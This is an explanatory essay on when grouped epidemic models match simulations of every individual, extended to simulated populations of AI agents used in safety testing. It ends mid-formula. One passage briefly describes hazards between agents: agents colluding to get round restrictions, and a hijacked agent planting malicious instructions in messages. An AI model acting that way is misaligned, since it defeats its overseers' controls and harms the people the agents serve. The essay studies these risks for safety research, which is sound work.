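# Grouping individuals in epidemic models and in simulations of AI agent populations

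## Individuals, groups and what a grouped model is meant to preserve

An epidemic model is a set of rules for working out how an infection spreads through a population. Some models represent every person separately. Others sort people into a few groups, such as those who can still catch the disease and those who have it, and track only the size of each group. Epidemiologists have long used both kinds, and because grouped models need much less computation, they have studied extensively when those models give the right answers. AI researchers have recently faced the same choice in simulating populations of hundreds to millions of AI agents (programs built on large language models that can act as well as write text). Running a language model for every agent costs enough that many researchers replace most of the agents with something simpler.

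### One disease in one town

Suppose ten people in a town of 10,000 have caught a new respiratory infection to which nobody is immune. An agent-based model represents every resident separately, each with a state (susceptible, infected or recovered) and a set of contacts (a household, a workplace or school, some friends). For each simulated day, the computer goes through every infected resident's contacts and uses random numbers to determine whether the infection passes to each one. Two runs with identical settings therefore give different epidemics, and the modeller needs many runs to see the range of possible outcomes. *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* (Danon, Ford and colleagues, 2011) describes a much larger agent-based model, which follows 1.5 million people in Portland, Oregon, through 180,000 places and links any two people who are in the same place at the same time.

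A compartmental model drops the residents and keeps the counts. The simplest standard version is the SIR model, named after its three compartments. Let S, I and R be the fractions of the town that are susceptible, infected and recovered, so that they add up to 1. Then:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left-hand side of each line is the rate at which that fraction changes. The term βSI is the flow of new infections from S to I. Rahmandad and Sterman, in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, derive the equivalent term for a slightly longer model by starting with one infected person, who has c contacts a day and passes the infection on in a fraction p of the contacts with susceptible people. If contacts happen at random, a fraction S of them are with susceptible people, so the person causes c × p × S new cases a day. Adding up over everyone infected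 gives c × p × S × I, so β is c × p. With eight contacts a day and a 5% chance of transmission, β is 0.4 per day.

The other term, γI, is the flow of recoveries. If the infection lasts five days on average, γ is 1/5, or 0.2 per day.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Each infected person causes β new cases a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ, which is 2 in the town. When only a fraction S of the town is susceptible, each infected person infects an average of R0 × S others. The number of people currently infected rises while R0 × S is above 1 and falls once it drops below 1, which happens here when half the town has caught the disease.

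These equations rest on three assumptions. The first is that all members of a compartment are alike. β and γ have one value each, so the model treats a bus driver the same as a retired person living alone. The second is that everyone mixes evenly. The product SI implies that each infected resident is equally likely to meet each susceptible one, whether they live in the same house or across town. The third is that the future depends only on the current counts, so someone infected an hour ago has the same chance of recovering in the next hour as someone who has been ill for a week. With γ at 0.2, 18% of patients recover within a day and 14% are still infectious after ten days, a much wider spread than in most infections.

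These assumptions are not literally true of any town. Modellers can relax them by degrees, for example by splitting each compartment by age or neighbourhood, or by counting whole people and making their moves between compartments random (a stochastic compartmental model). Rahmandad and Sterman accordingly treat the two kinds of model as regions on a spectrum of aggregation, with several types between them.

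### Naming the outcome

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed model with one that tracks fewer, aggregate quantities. The claim that a coarse-graining "preserves the dynamics" has a definite meaning only when an outcome is specified, because a grouped model can get the total number of cases right and the date of the peak wrong by a month. The aggregation error is the difference between a chosen outcome in the detailed model and the same outcome in the grouped model, so a pair of models has a separate aggregation error for each outcome. Six outcomes matter most for what follows.

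| Outcome | What it measures | The SIR answer for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an outbreak occurs | Whether the infection spreads widely or dies out after a few cases | It spreads, because R0 is above 1 |
| Early growth | How fast cases multiply while nearly everyone is susceptible | Cases double about every 3.5 days |
| Peak size and timing | The largest share of people infected at once, and when | About 15%, around day 34 |
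| Final size | The share of people ever infected | About 80% |
| Response to an intervention | How far a policy changes any of the above | Halving everyone's contacts from the first day stops growth |
| Probability of a rare event | The chance of some specified, unlikely occurrence | None, because the equations contain no chance |

The first row shows how much can depend on circumstances, here the number of initial cases. If the town starts with one case and almost everyone is susceptible, the patient either recovers before infecting anyone (probability 0.2/0.6, or one third) or infects somebody first (two thirds), which leaves two patients in the same position. If q is the probability that one patient's chain of infection dies out, then q = 1/3 + (2/3)q², and the relevant solution is one half. The equations therefore predict an outbreak with certainty when the true chance is about 50%. With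 ten initial cases, the chance that all ten chains die out is about one in a thousand, so the same equations are nearly right. The error in the single-case town comes from replacing chance with averages, not from sorting people into groups.

The SIR model also cannot evaluate interventions that work by targeting particular people. In the model, vaccinating a random half of the town beforehand brings the reproduction number down to 1. Vaccinating the half with the most contacts has the same effect, because the model gives everyone the same number of contacts.

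Other differences between models can be mistaken for aggregation error, as happened in a dispute about smallpox. As Rahmandad and Sterman recount it, Kaplan, Craft and Wein used a compartmental model of a city of 10 million in 2002 and found that vaccinating everyone after an attack would save many more lives than tracing and vaccinating contacts. Halloran and colleagues, with an agent-based model of 2,000 people, preferred contact tracing, and Epstein and colleagues, with 800 people, preferred a mixture. Danon and colleagues summarise the 2,000-person study differently, reporting that it favoured early mass vaccination where few people were immune. When Kaplan and Wein ran the compartmental model with the Halloran group's parameters, it closely reproduced the agent-based results, so its crude mixing assumptions probably did not cause the disagreement. A fair measurement of aggregation error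 therefore holds the parameters, the population and the policy fixed, and changes only the grouping.

### Populations of AI agents and what they cost

An LLM agent is a large language model given the means to act over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition with four parts: a language model that reasons and plans, modules that take in information, modules that operate tools such as email or a code interpreter, and a memory that lasts between interactions.

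To predict how agents will behave after release, developers can run a simulated deployment, a test in an imitation of the setting where the agents would be used. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They also used some 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside the company, with a second language model imitating the responses of the agents' tools. From these replays they estimated how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur after release. Each replay is run separately, so the agents never interact with one another.

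Other simulations place many agents in a shared environment. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which 100 agents bought on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, so speed gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five small societies of agents for 15 days with identical roles and starting conditions. Only the underlying language models differed, and the outcomes ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the whole population. Akkil and colleagues conclude that the unit of safety analysis should be the deployed system, meaning the agents and their environment, rather than the single model.

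These populations are small because every decision by every agent takes at least one call to a language model. The clearest figures come from Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, who simulated public opinion after an imaginary gas attack on a subway. Each agent had a profile based on a real survey respondent, saw summaries of its neighbours' opinions, and picked one of five answers in each of eight rounds. With 100,000 agents, the full simulation made 800,000 calls, took 14.7 hours and cost $60.14. With ten million, it made 80 million calls and took nine and a half days.

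Sixty dollars is not much, but it paid for close to the cheapest decisions an agent can make, multiple-choice answers from a small model. Williams and colleagues note, however, that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If 100,000 agents each did one task of 200 calls, they would make 20 million calls, costing about $1,500 at the subway study's prices. The real figure would be far higher, since working agents read long documents and usually run on more expensive models. Time is a constraint too. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulation with 200,000 residents who each make a decision every 15 minutes, would need about 19 million calls per simulated day. At the half-second to two seconds per call assumed in its cost analysis, one machine answering them in turn would take about 110 to 440 days.

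Designers therefore look for ways to reduce computation. GenWorld's residents use a lookup table prepared in advance. In OASIS, a simulated social network that can hold up to a million agents, many actions involve no language model, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches one billion by using surrogates, which are fitted rules that replace the agents and need less computation. A simulated population reported in the millions has thus often already been simplified.

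Danon and colleagues mention an influenza model of the whole United States that needed about 192 hours of processor time for a single run. Rahmandad and Sterman add that individual detail also makes a model harder to understand and leaves less effort for things that may matter more, such as how people change their behaviour once an outbreak starts. On this view, grouping can sometimes improve an analysis because it frees resources for testing more assumptions.

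The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds AI safety research, is more cautious about simplifying agents. *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, its call for research proposals, asks for simulations that capture the behaviour of the most advanced agents "rather than coarse abstractions", though it also invites work on using smaller models as faithful proxies for larger ones.

### Why rare interactions make grouping harder

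The reason for this wariness is that safety researchers often care mainly about the 1% of agents that a method gets wrong, even though such an error barely changes the total in a simulated opinion poll. Li and colleagues list hazards that exist only between agents: several agents may cooperate to get round a restriction that binds each one separately, one agent's error may cascade through others, or a hijacked agent may slip malicious instructions into messages that others read. Tests of single agents cannot predict these hazards. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents, and add that a large number of agents is not enough without sustained interaction among them. Theirs is a position paper, but some measurements support the broader claim.

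In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a financial market in which a minority of agents spread false information to push up a price. They counted a run as a collapse if the false information spread widely and the market was severely disrupted. The chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of agents were harmful in a market of 100, but when only 2.2% were harmful in a market of 2,000. Most of the agents followed fixed rules and only a few used a language model, so the exact figures may not carry over to real LLM agents. Still, the effect of population size is a problem for models written in fractions, such as the SIR equations, which give the same course for 100 individuals as for 2,000 if the starting fractions are the same. A safety limit based on the small market's threshold would have been more than double the threshold in the large one.

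Rare events also make simulation more expensive. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's practical limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. Where agents interact, researchers have to rerun the entire population. If a chain of events happens in one run out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the price and speed of the 100,000-agent opinion study, those runs would cost $180,000 and take five years if done one after another.

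Rare interactions are therefore a reason both for and against grouping. Finding them without grouping takes more runs and larger populations than most researchers can afford. But grouping saves money by discarding differences between individuals, and those differences may produce the rare interactions. When does a model of a few groups give the same results as a simulation of every individual, and for which outcomes? Which of the conditions that epidemiologists have found for safe grouping still hold when the individuals are AI agents and the outcome is a rare interaction between them?

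## Mathematical conditions for accurate grouping

In some populations, a grouped model that only counts the infected gives exactly the same probabilities as a model that follows every person. A simple test identifies these populations. Most real populations fail it, and the rest of the theory is about how large the resulting error is.

### The test for exact grouping

Three people, a, b and c, form a line in which b has contact with both a and c, but a and c never meet. An infected person infects each susceptible contact at a rate τ, meaning that the chance of infection in any very short period is τ times its length. Infected people recover at a rate γ and can then catch the disease again. Each person is either susceptible or infected, so the line has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 detailed states. A modeller who only wants to know how many people are infected might hope to track only that number, which has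 four possible values.

Once one person is infected, the number infected no longer determines the rate of the next infection. If that person is b, both a and c are at risk and the total rate is 2τ, but if it is a or c, only b is at risk and the rate is τ. With two people infected, the rate is 2τ if they are a and c, because both can infect b, but τ if they are b and one end, because only b can infect the other end.

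KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, set out the general test, which mathematicians call Dynkin's criterion. A grouping is exact if all the detailed states in a group have the same total rate of moving into each other group. In symbols, let q(x, y) be the rate of moving from detailed state x to detailed state y. Then for any two states x and z in the same group, and for every other group H:

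Σ q(x, y) = Σ q(z, y), where both sums run over all the states y in H.

A grouping that meets the criterion is called lumpable. A set of fixed rates for the groups can reproduce the detailed model from every starting point if and only if the grouping is lumpable.

*Mean-Field Approximation of Dynamics on Networks* (Ward, Timár and Simon, 2025) uses the three-person line to show how a finer grouping can help. A modeller could track whether the person in the centre is infected and how many of the people at the ends are.

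| Centre (b) | Infected ends | Detailed states in the group | Total rate of new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 0 | Nobody infected | 0 |
| Susceptible | 1 | Only a; only c | τ |
| Susceptible | 2 | a and c | 2τ |
| Infected | 0 | Only b | 2τ |
| Infected | 1 | a and b; b and c | τ |
| Infected | 2 | Everybody infected | 0 |

Two of the groups contain a pair of detailed states, and the states in each pair have the same infection and recovery rates, so the six-state model is exact. If a and c also meet, so that the line becomes a triangle, even the plain count of infected people is exact. One infected person always has two susceptible contacts, and two infected people always share one susceptible contact, so the total infection rate is 2τ in both cases.

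A grouping can pass the test without being useful. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that putting all the states into one group always passes, but the resulting model shows only that the population is in some state.

Using the count for the line introduces an error that depends on who is infected first. The grouped model has only one infection rate for "one infected", and the natural choice is the average over the three possibilities, (2τ + τ + τ)/3 = 4τ/3. If γ equals τ, the chance that a single infected person infects somebody before recovering is 2/3 in the detailed model when that person is b, and 1/2 when it is a or c. In the grouped model it is 4/7, or 57%. When the first case is a random member of the line, the true figure is 56%, so the error is small. When the first case is always b, the true figure is 67%, and the grouped model is almost ten percentage points too low.

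A grouping that fails the test also has memory, meaning that the past of the grouped process helps to predict its future even when its present state is known. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, illustrate this with 100 simulated individuals who each hold one of two opinions and usually copy whoever they meet. The individuals belong to two communities of 50 and mostly meet members of their own. If 50 people in total hold the first opinion, they may make up one whole community, in which case most meetings change nothing, or they may be spread evenly over both, in which case opinions change often. The total is the same in both cases, but earlier totals help to show which one applies. Atay and colleagues calculated how much earlier totals improve the prediction of the next one, and found no improvement when people met members of both communities equally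 often. Counting each community separately also removes the problem, and needs 51 × 51 = 2,601 states.

### Interchangeable people

Exact groupings like these depend on people being interchangeable. Swapping the names of a and c in the line leaves every contact in place, as does any reshuffling of the three names in the triangle. Mathematicians call such a renaming an automorphism of the network. If such a renaming turns detailed state x into detailed state z, then every event that can happen in x has a counterpart in z with the same rate, and the same renaming relates the states that follow. Grouping all the states that these renamings can turn into one another therefore always satisfies Dynkin's criterion. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues credit this method to a 2011 paper by Simon, Taylor and Kiss on diseases that people can catch repeatedly, and prove that it also works when individuals have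 more than two states.

How much the method saves depends heavily on the network. Twenty people who are each susceptible or infected have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, detailed states.

| Contacts among 20 people | What the grouped model tracks | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | Number infected | 21 |
| One hub meets the 19 others, who never meet | State of the hub; number of others infected | 40 |
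| Two communities of ten, each evenly mixed | Number infected in each community | 121 |
| A ring, where each person meets two neighbours | Pattern around the ring, ignoring rotation and reflection | About 27,000 |
| No two people interchangeable | Every person | 1,048,576 |

The network in which everyone meets everyone corresponds to the even mixing of the SIR model. KhudaBukhsh, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Survival Dynamical Systems for the Population-level Analysis of Epidemics*, note that under this assumption the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people form an exactly lumpable grouping. For the town of 10,000 in the previous section, this grouping reduces the number of states from a 4,772-digit number to about 50 million possible combinations of counts, without losing any information needed to predict the counts. A stochastic compartmental model of an evenly mixed town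 therefore gives exactly the same probabilities for the counts as the agent-based model. If the two models' results differ when compared over many runs, one of them contains a mistake.

Even when people mix evenly, they must also follow the same rules for grouping to be exact. Atay and colleagues show that the symmetries available for grouping come from both the network of contacts and the rule by which individuals change state, and that irregularities in either reduce these symmetries. If one resident of an evenly mixed town is twice as infectious as the others, an exact model has to track that resident separately.

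Real contact networks have few symmetries. Two residents are interchangeable only if some renaming of the whole town swaps them without changing who meets whom. Having eight contacts each is not enough, because their contacts must also have matching contacts, and so on outwards. Two small children who meet only the same parents would qualify, but two office workers almost never would. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues cite proofs that large random networks of several kinds almost certainly have no symmetry. Finding all the symmetries of a large network also takes too much computation to be practical. Großmann and Bortolussi (2019), in *Reducing Spreading Processes on Networks to Markov Population Models*, add that even where researchers can find symmetries, the saving is too small to make realistic models solvable.

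### Grouping people who are only similar

People can also be grouped by local symmetry. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues treat two people as locally symmetric if their surroundings in the network have the same shape out to a chosen number of steps. At one step, the two people must have the same number of contacts, linked to each other in the same pattern. At two steps, the comparison also includes their contacts' contacts. As the number of steps grows, the groups get smaller, until the comparison covers the whole network and only true symmetries are left.

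The resulting model is approximate, but KhudaBukhsh and colleagues prove that adding a step to the comparison never increases its error. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which expresses how far the transition probabilities of one random process differ from those of another. They also calculated it for three standard kinds of random network with ten members each. The error fell steeply with every added step, but grouping also simplified the model much less because there was less left to group.

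This measure weights each detailed state by how often the process visits it in the long run, so a grouping can get the rates badly wrong in a state that almost never occurs and still have a very small measured error. The theorem therefore gives much less assurance about unusual configurations that might lead to something dangerous than about typical behaviour.

Großmann and Bortolussi take a more flexible approach, in which the modeller divides people into sets by any criterion and counts the infected in each set. They calculate the grouped model's rates by averaging over all the detailed states that fit the counts, treating these states as equally likely. The figure of 4τ/3 for the line is an average of this kind. They tested several ways of dividing up a random network of 13 people, which has 8,192 detailed states and is small enough to solve exactly. Dividing people by their number of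 contacts worked about as well as dividing them by their position in the network, for the same number of states, and both worked noticeably better than dividing them at random.

The test was probably fairly easy, because it began with all 8,192 states equally likely. The averaging assumption was therefore exactly true at the start, and about half the people were infected. An outbreak that begins with one case looks quite different, since the next few cases are all contacts of the first or of each other.

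Ward and colleagues connect this averaging to the equations that epidemiologists actually use. These are mean-field models, in which each individual responds to a population average instead of to particular others, and researchers had usually derived them by plausible arguments about probability. Ward and colleagues start from the full detailed model, divide the people into sets and average the rates. With a single set, the total rate of new infections comes out as

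τ × z × S × I / (N − 1),

where N is the number of people, S and I are the numbers susceptible and infected, and z is the average number of contacts per person. In the line, z is 4/3 and N − 1 is 2, so one infected and two susceptible people give 4τ/3, as before. In a large population the formula turns into the βSI term of the SIR model, with β equal to τz.

Finer divisions produce other well-known models. Putting everyone with the same number of contacts in one set gives a standard model for populations with uneven contacts. Putting each individual in a separate set and averaging over many copies of the network gives equations for each person's chance of being infected. A model with M states and P sets needs M × P equations, so an SIR model with ten age groups needs 30.

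This derivation shows exactly where the errors come from. Part of the error comes from treating a finite population as infinitely large, and it vanishes as the population grows. The rest comes from the choice of sets, which Ward and colleagues call the main source of error and an uncontrolled one. A larger population does not remove this error. For example, if a city consists of a million separate three-person lines, an average that is wrong for one line is wrong for the city. Nobody has a general formula for the size of this error. Ward and colleagues call estimating it a critical open challenge, and an earlier attempt for one simple model produced an expression that still depended on the full detailed model.

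In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) trace the error to a single step, averaging the rates of the different detailed states in each group. The less these rates vary within a group, the closer the grouping is to exact. They reduce the variation by also counting links, such as those between a susceptible and an infected person. In the three-person line, this distinguishes an infected centre (two such links) from an infected end (one) and recovers the six exact groups.

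In larger networks, counting links determines the current rate of infection, which is τ times the number of links between susceptible and infected people. Some error remains because the next infection changes that number by an amount that depends on the newly infected person's other contacts, which the counts do not include. Großmann and Bortolussi also found that counting links gave a better trade-off between accuracy and number of states than counting people. How much uneven contacts and clustering distort real epidemic models is a separate, empirical question.

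These derivations apply when individuals change state one at a time, everyone follows the same rule, and the rate of change rises in proportion to the number of neighbours in a given state. These conditions describe infection well, but they exclude threshold rules, such as a person adopting a new habit only after three friends have done so. Ward and colleagues list such rules among the exceptions.

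### What a large population fixes

Even when grouping by counts is exact, the counts change at random, and the SIR equations replace this randomness with a single curve. The usual justification is a theorem that Thomas Kurtz proved in the 1970s. Roughly, the larger the population, the closer the random shares of susceptible, infected and recovered people stay to the solution of the equations over any fixed period.

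Timár and colleagues set out several conditions for the theorem. Each event must change the counts by a limited number of people, so that it changes the shares by about 1/N in a population of N. The total rate of each kind of event must be N times some function of the shares alone. In the SIR model this function is βSI for infections, so a town twice the size with the same shares has twice as many infections a day. A small difference in the shares must cause only a proportionately small difference in the function's value. Finally, the starting shares must approach fixed values as N grows.

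With several groups, each group must also keep a positive share of the population as the population grows, a requirement Ward and colleagues state explicitly. A group that makes up 10% of the population meets this requirement because it grows with the population, but a group of five unusually well-connected people does not. There are still only five of them in a city of ten million, so chance affects what happens among them as much as it would in a village.

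Random counts of independent events vary by roughly the square root of their average, and this determines the size of the remaining error. If the equations predict 100 infections on a certain day, the actual number will typically be within about 10 of that. Over a period in which much of a population of N people catches the disease, the accumulated variation is around √N people, or 1/√N of the population. That is about 10% when N is 100 and 1% when N is 10,000, though both figures must be multiplied by a constant that depends on the disease and the length of the period. *Moderate deviations and extinction of an epidemic* (2019) gives the precise result, which is that the gap between the random process and the equations, multiplied by √N, approaches a random process with a bell-shaped distribution as N grows.

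Making the approximation ten times more accurate therefore requires a population a hundred times larger. But large gaps become improbable much faster than this scaling suggests. *Large deviations for infectious diseases models* (2016) proves that, for a fixed period and well-behaved rates, the probability that the gap ever exceeds a given size falls at least exponentially as N grows.

In a small experiment reported in *Mean-Field Based Comparison of Two Age-Dependent SIR Models*, Popper, Bicher and Schneckenreither (2015) simulated an invented disease among 8,000 agents, whose contacts and chances of infection, recovery and death depended only on age. They also solved the matching equations, and the results were almost indistinguishable in both scenarios they tried. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts differences of around 1% with 8,000 agents. It is evidence that the theorem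 works when its conditions hold, and Popper and colleagues built the model to satisfy them.

The restriction to a fixed period matters. If people can catch the disease repeatedly and R0 is 2, the equations settle permanently at a level where half the population is infected. But in any finite population, the disease will eventually die out by chance, when everyone infected happens to recover before infecting anyone else. The typical time until this happens grows exponentially with the population, so the equations may be accurate for centuries and still wrong about the final outcome.

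For this kind of disease, *An elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field equations* (2015) also shows that the equations overstate the average number of people infected. To see why, suppose half the runs have nobody infected and the other half have 40% infected, for an average of 20%. New infections depend on the infected share times the susceptible share. Applying the equations to the average gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the true average over the runs is half of 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.12. The difference equals the variance of the infected share, so it is zero when that share is the same in every run.

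### Why the number of initial cases matters

Outbreaks often violate the condition on starting shares. KhudaBukhsh, Choi and colleagues assume that the number of people infected at the start grows in proportion to the population, but real outbreaks tend to begin with a few cases, regardless of the city's size.

If the initial number of infected people is fixed, their share of the population shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the equations with nobody infected predict that nobody ever will be. Over a fixed period this prediction is correct for large N, but it isn't useful because it misses the outbreak that comes later. In the example town, where the number of cases grows at about 20% a day, one case takes about 35 days to become 1,000, or 10% of the 10,000 residents. In a city of a million, reaching 10% takes about 58 days. In a large enough city, the outbreak reaches a substantial share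 of residents only after any period chosen in advance has ended.

The equations can instead start from the true small share of people infected, such as ten cases in 10,000. Their accuracy then depends mainly on the number of initial cases and hardly at all on the population size. While nearly everyone is susceptible, a standard formula gives the variation between runs. After 20 days, the average number of people infected is about 550, with a standard deviation of about 54% of that. The percentage is the same in a city of ten million with ten initial cases, but it falls to about 5% if the city starts with 1,000. Ten cases seemed sufficient earlier for the equations to be nearly right about whether the town has an outbreak, but they are clearly too few for predicting how many people will be ill three weeks later.

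An epidemic can die out by chance even in a very large population. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) shows that when R0 is above 1, the share of people ever infected has two possible values in the limit of an infinitely large population, and one of them is zero. A single curve cannot represent both values.

*A Law of Large Numbers for SIR on the Stochastic Block Model* (2024) therefore treats the two kinds of start separately. It models a network of communities in which the chance that two people have contact depends only on their communities. When the initial cases make up a positive share of the population, the course and final size of the epidemic converge to the solution of a set of equations. The proof also assumes that the initial cases are chosen at random. Otherwise, they could all belong to a cluster with no links to anyone else, and the epidemic could not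 spread further, whatever the equations predicted.

### How small errors grow

Errors from the choice of groups recur at every step of the grouped model and do not average out. Whether they stay small depends on how much later steps shrink or amplify them.

Atay and colleagues define the error of a single step by comparing two calculations that start from the same detailed state. One advances the detailed model by one step and then groups the result. The other groups the state first and then advances the grouped model by one step. The one-step error, ε, is the largest difference between the two results over all the detailed states of interest. (In a random model, the comparison is between averages or probabilities.) The other quantity needed is a factor L such that two runs of the grouped model that start a distance d apart are at most L × d apart one step later.

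After one step the total error is at most ε. During the second step, the model multiplies this by up to L and adds up to ε again, giving ε + Lε. Continuing in this way for T steps gives

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the sum is simply εT.

Suppose the one-step error ε is 0.1% of the population and T is 20. The bound is about 19% if L = 1.2 and 2% if L = 1. If L = 0.8, it stays below 0.5% however long the model runs, because earlier errors shrink at each step. The same one-step error can therefore lead to a small or large final error, so measuring ε alone is not enough to establish that the grouping is accurate over the whole run.

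At the start of the town's outbreak, L is about 1.2. Nearly everyone is susceptible, so the infected share grows by β − γ, or 20%, per day, and any small difference in that share between two runs of the model grows at the same rate. If all transmission stopped, the infected share would shrink by 20% a day and L would be 0.8. In general, for the number of people currently infected, L is above 1 while the outbreak is growing and below 1 once it's in decline. Grouped models are therefore most sensitive to small errors while the outbreak is growing, which is also when forecasts are most valuable.

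*Elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field model for the SIR process* (2015) uses a continuous-time version of the same bound, which helps explain why Kurtz's theorem needs a fixed period. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with time, multiplied by an error that shrinks as the population grows. For any fixed period, a large enough population makes the product as small as one likes. If the period also grows, the exponential factor may grow faster than the error shrinks.

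The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every step adds the largest possible error in the most damaging direction, whereas real errors often partly cancel. It also expresses ε as a share of the whole population, which can be misleading early in an epidemic. When only ten people in the town are infected, an error of 0.1% of the population is as large as the outbreak itself and would make the model useless. A relative error is more informative at this stage. If the grouped model multiplies cases by 1.212 each day and the detailed model multiplies them by 1.2, the grouped model's count is 1% too high after one day and 22% too high after 20.

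A model that overestimates the number of cases by 22% can still make some useful forecasts. Cases in the town grow by about 22% a day, so the model's epidemic runs about a day ahead of the real one, but the height of its peak may be almost right. The error matters more to a hospital planning for a particular date than to a government estimating how bad the worst week will be.

During the decline, errors shrink in the number of people infected at a given moment, but not in the number who have ever caught the disease. In the SIR model, people who have recovered stay recovered, so if two runs differ in how many people have had the disease by the time transmission ends, the difference is permanent. For final size, L is never below 1, and an error from the growing phase can remain in the total after the outbreak is over.

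## How uneven contacts and clustering cause errors

When an epidemic model groups unlike people together, the size and direction of the error depend on how unevenly contacts are spread, who mixes with whom, whether people keep meeting the same few others, and how many steps of contact separate distant members of the population. Depending on the feature, a one-group model may fail to predict an outbreak or predict three times too many cases. Adding one or two variables often removes most of the error.

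### People with different numbers of contacts

Suppose 90% of a large population have one contact a day and the other 10% have 11. A person's contact rate is c, the share of people with that rate is f(c), and the average rate is ⟨c⟩, which here is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. When everyone else is susceptible, an infected person with contact rate c infects an average of qc others. If each contact has an 8% chance of transmission and the infection lasts five days, q is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4.

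A one-group model gives everyone the average rate of 2. Its R0 is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and it predicts no outbreak.

The mistake is to assume that the people who catch the disease are average. If people meet others in proportion to those others' contact rates, the next person an infection reaches has rate c with probability c × f(c)/⟨c⟩. In the example, 55% of all contacts are with the very active 10%, because they account for 1.1 of the average of 2. Each newly infected person with rate c then infects qc others, so the average over everyone the infection reaches is

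R0 = Σ [c f(c)/⟨c⟩] × qc = q⟨c²⟩/⟨c⟩,

where ⟨c²⟩ is the average of the squared contact rates. Here ⟨c²⟩ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 121 = 13, and R0 = 0.4 × 13/2 = 2.6. A first case picked at random infects only 0.8 others on average, but from the next generation on, each case infects 2.6.

The same formula can be written as q⟨c⟩ × (1 + variance/⟨c⟩²), so the one-group model's estimate is too low by a factor that depends only on how uneven the contacts are. In the example, the variance is 9 and the factor is 3.25. The formula applies because active people are both easier to infect and more likely to infect others. If people differ in how many cases they cause but not in how easily they catch the disease, the effects are different.

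A modeller who estimated R0 from the early growth in cases would get 2.6 and might put that into a one-group model. This repairs the early growth but makes the final size badly wrong. In a one-group model, the share z who ever catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 z),

which gives about 90% when R0 is 2.6. With several contact rates, let x be the share of all contacts that are with people who catch the disease at some point. Over the whole epidemic, a person with rate c can expect qcx transmissions, and escapes all of them with probability e^(−qcx). The final-size equations are therefore

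z(c) = 1 − e^(−qcx)

x = Σ c f(c) z(c)/⟨c⟩.

For the two groups, the second equation becomes x = 0.45(1 − e^(−0.4x)) + 0.55(1 − e^(−4.4x)), which gives x = 0.61. About 22% of the less active people and 93% of the very active people catch the disease, or 29% of the whole population. *Edge-Based Compartmental Modeling for Infectious Disease Spread Part I* (Miller, Slim and Volz, 2011) derives equivalent formulas for R0 and final size when contacts are too brief to be repeated.

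| Outcome | One group, average contacts | One group, R0 set to 2.6 | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Share ever infected | None | About 90% | About 29% |
| Share already infected when the reproduction number falls to 1 | Not applicable | 62% | 15% |
| Vaccination needed to prevent an outbreak | None | 62% | 62% if random; 7% if only very active people get it |

The epidemic ends early because it removes the very active people first. Once they are all immune, each remaining case infects an average of only 0.18 others. A single number for the whole population cannot represent this change in who is still susceptible. Splitting the population into two groups captures it, and leaves no further error if the population is large and has only two contact rates.

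A model also needs to be right about who meets whom. If the very active people met only each other, their R0 would be 4.4 and nearly all of them would catch the disease, but the infection would die out among everyone else. With the same contact rates, the epidemic would infect 10% of the population instead of 29%. Modellers usually represent such patterns with a matrix of contact rates between groups. Danon and colleagues judge that this approach is often reliable, but for reasons that vary by disease. The spread of sexually transmitted infections depends mainly on the extreme variation in people's numbers of partners. For infections that spread through ordinary social contact, people's tendency to meet others of their own age matters more.

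### Households and workplaces

Dividing people by contact rate or age still assumes that any member of one group is equally likely to meet any member of another. But people who live together repeatedly expose the same few people, and soon there is no one left in the household to infect.

In a large town of couples, a disease can spread if each infected person has a 50% chance of infecting their partner and also infects an average of 0.8 people elsewhere, picked at random. An infection that enters a household leads to an average of 1.5 cases there, including the first. Each of those people infects an average of 0.8 people in other households, so each infected household infects an average of 1.2 others. A model that left out transmission between partners would have an R0 of 0.8 and predict no outbreak.

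Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, proved this as a general result. They separate local contacts, which are within a household or other small group, from global contacts, which are with anyone in the population. Their household reproduction number is

R* = μ × R_G,

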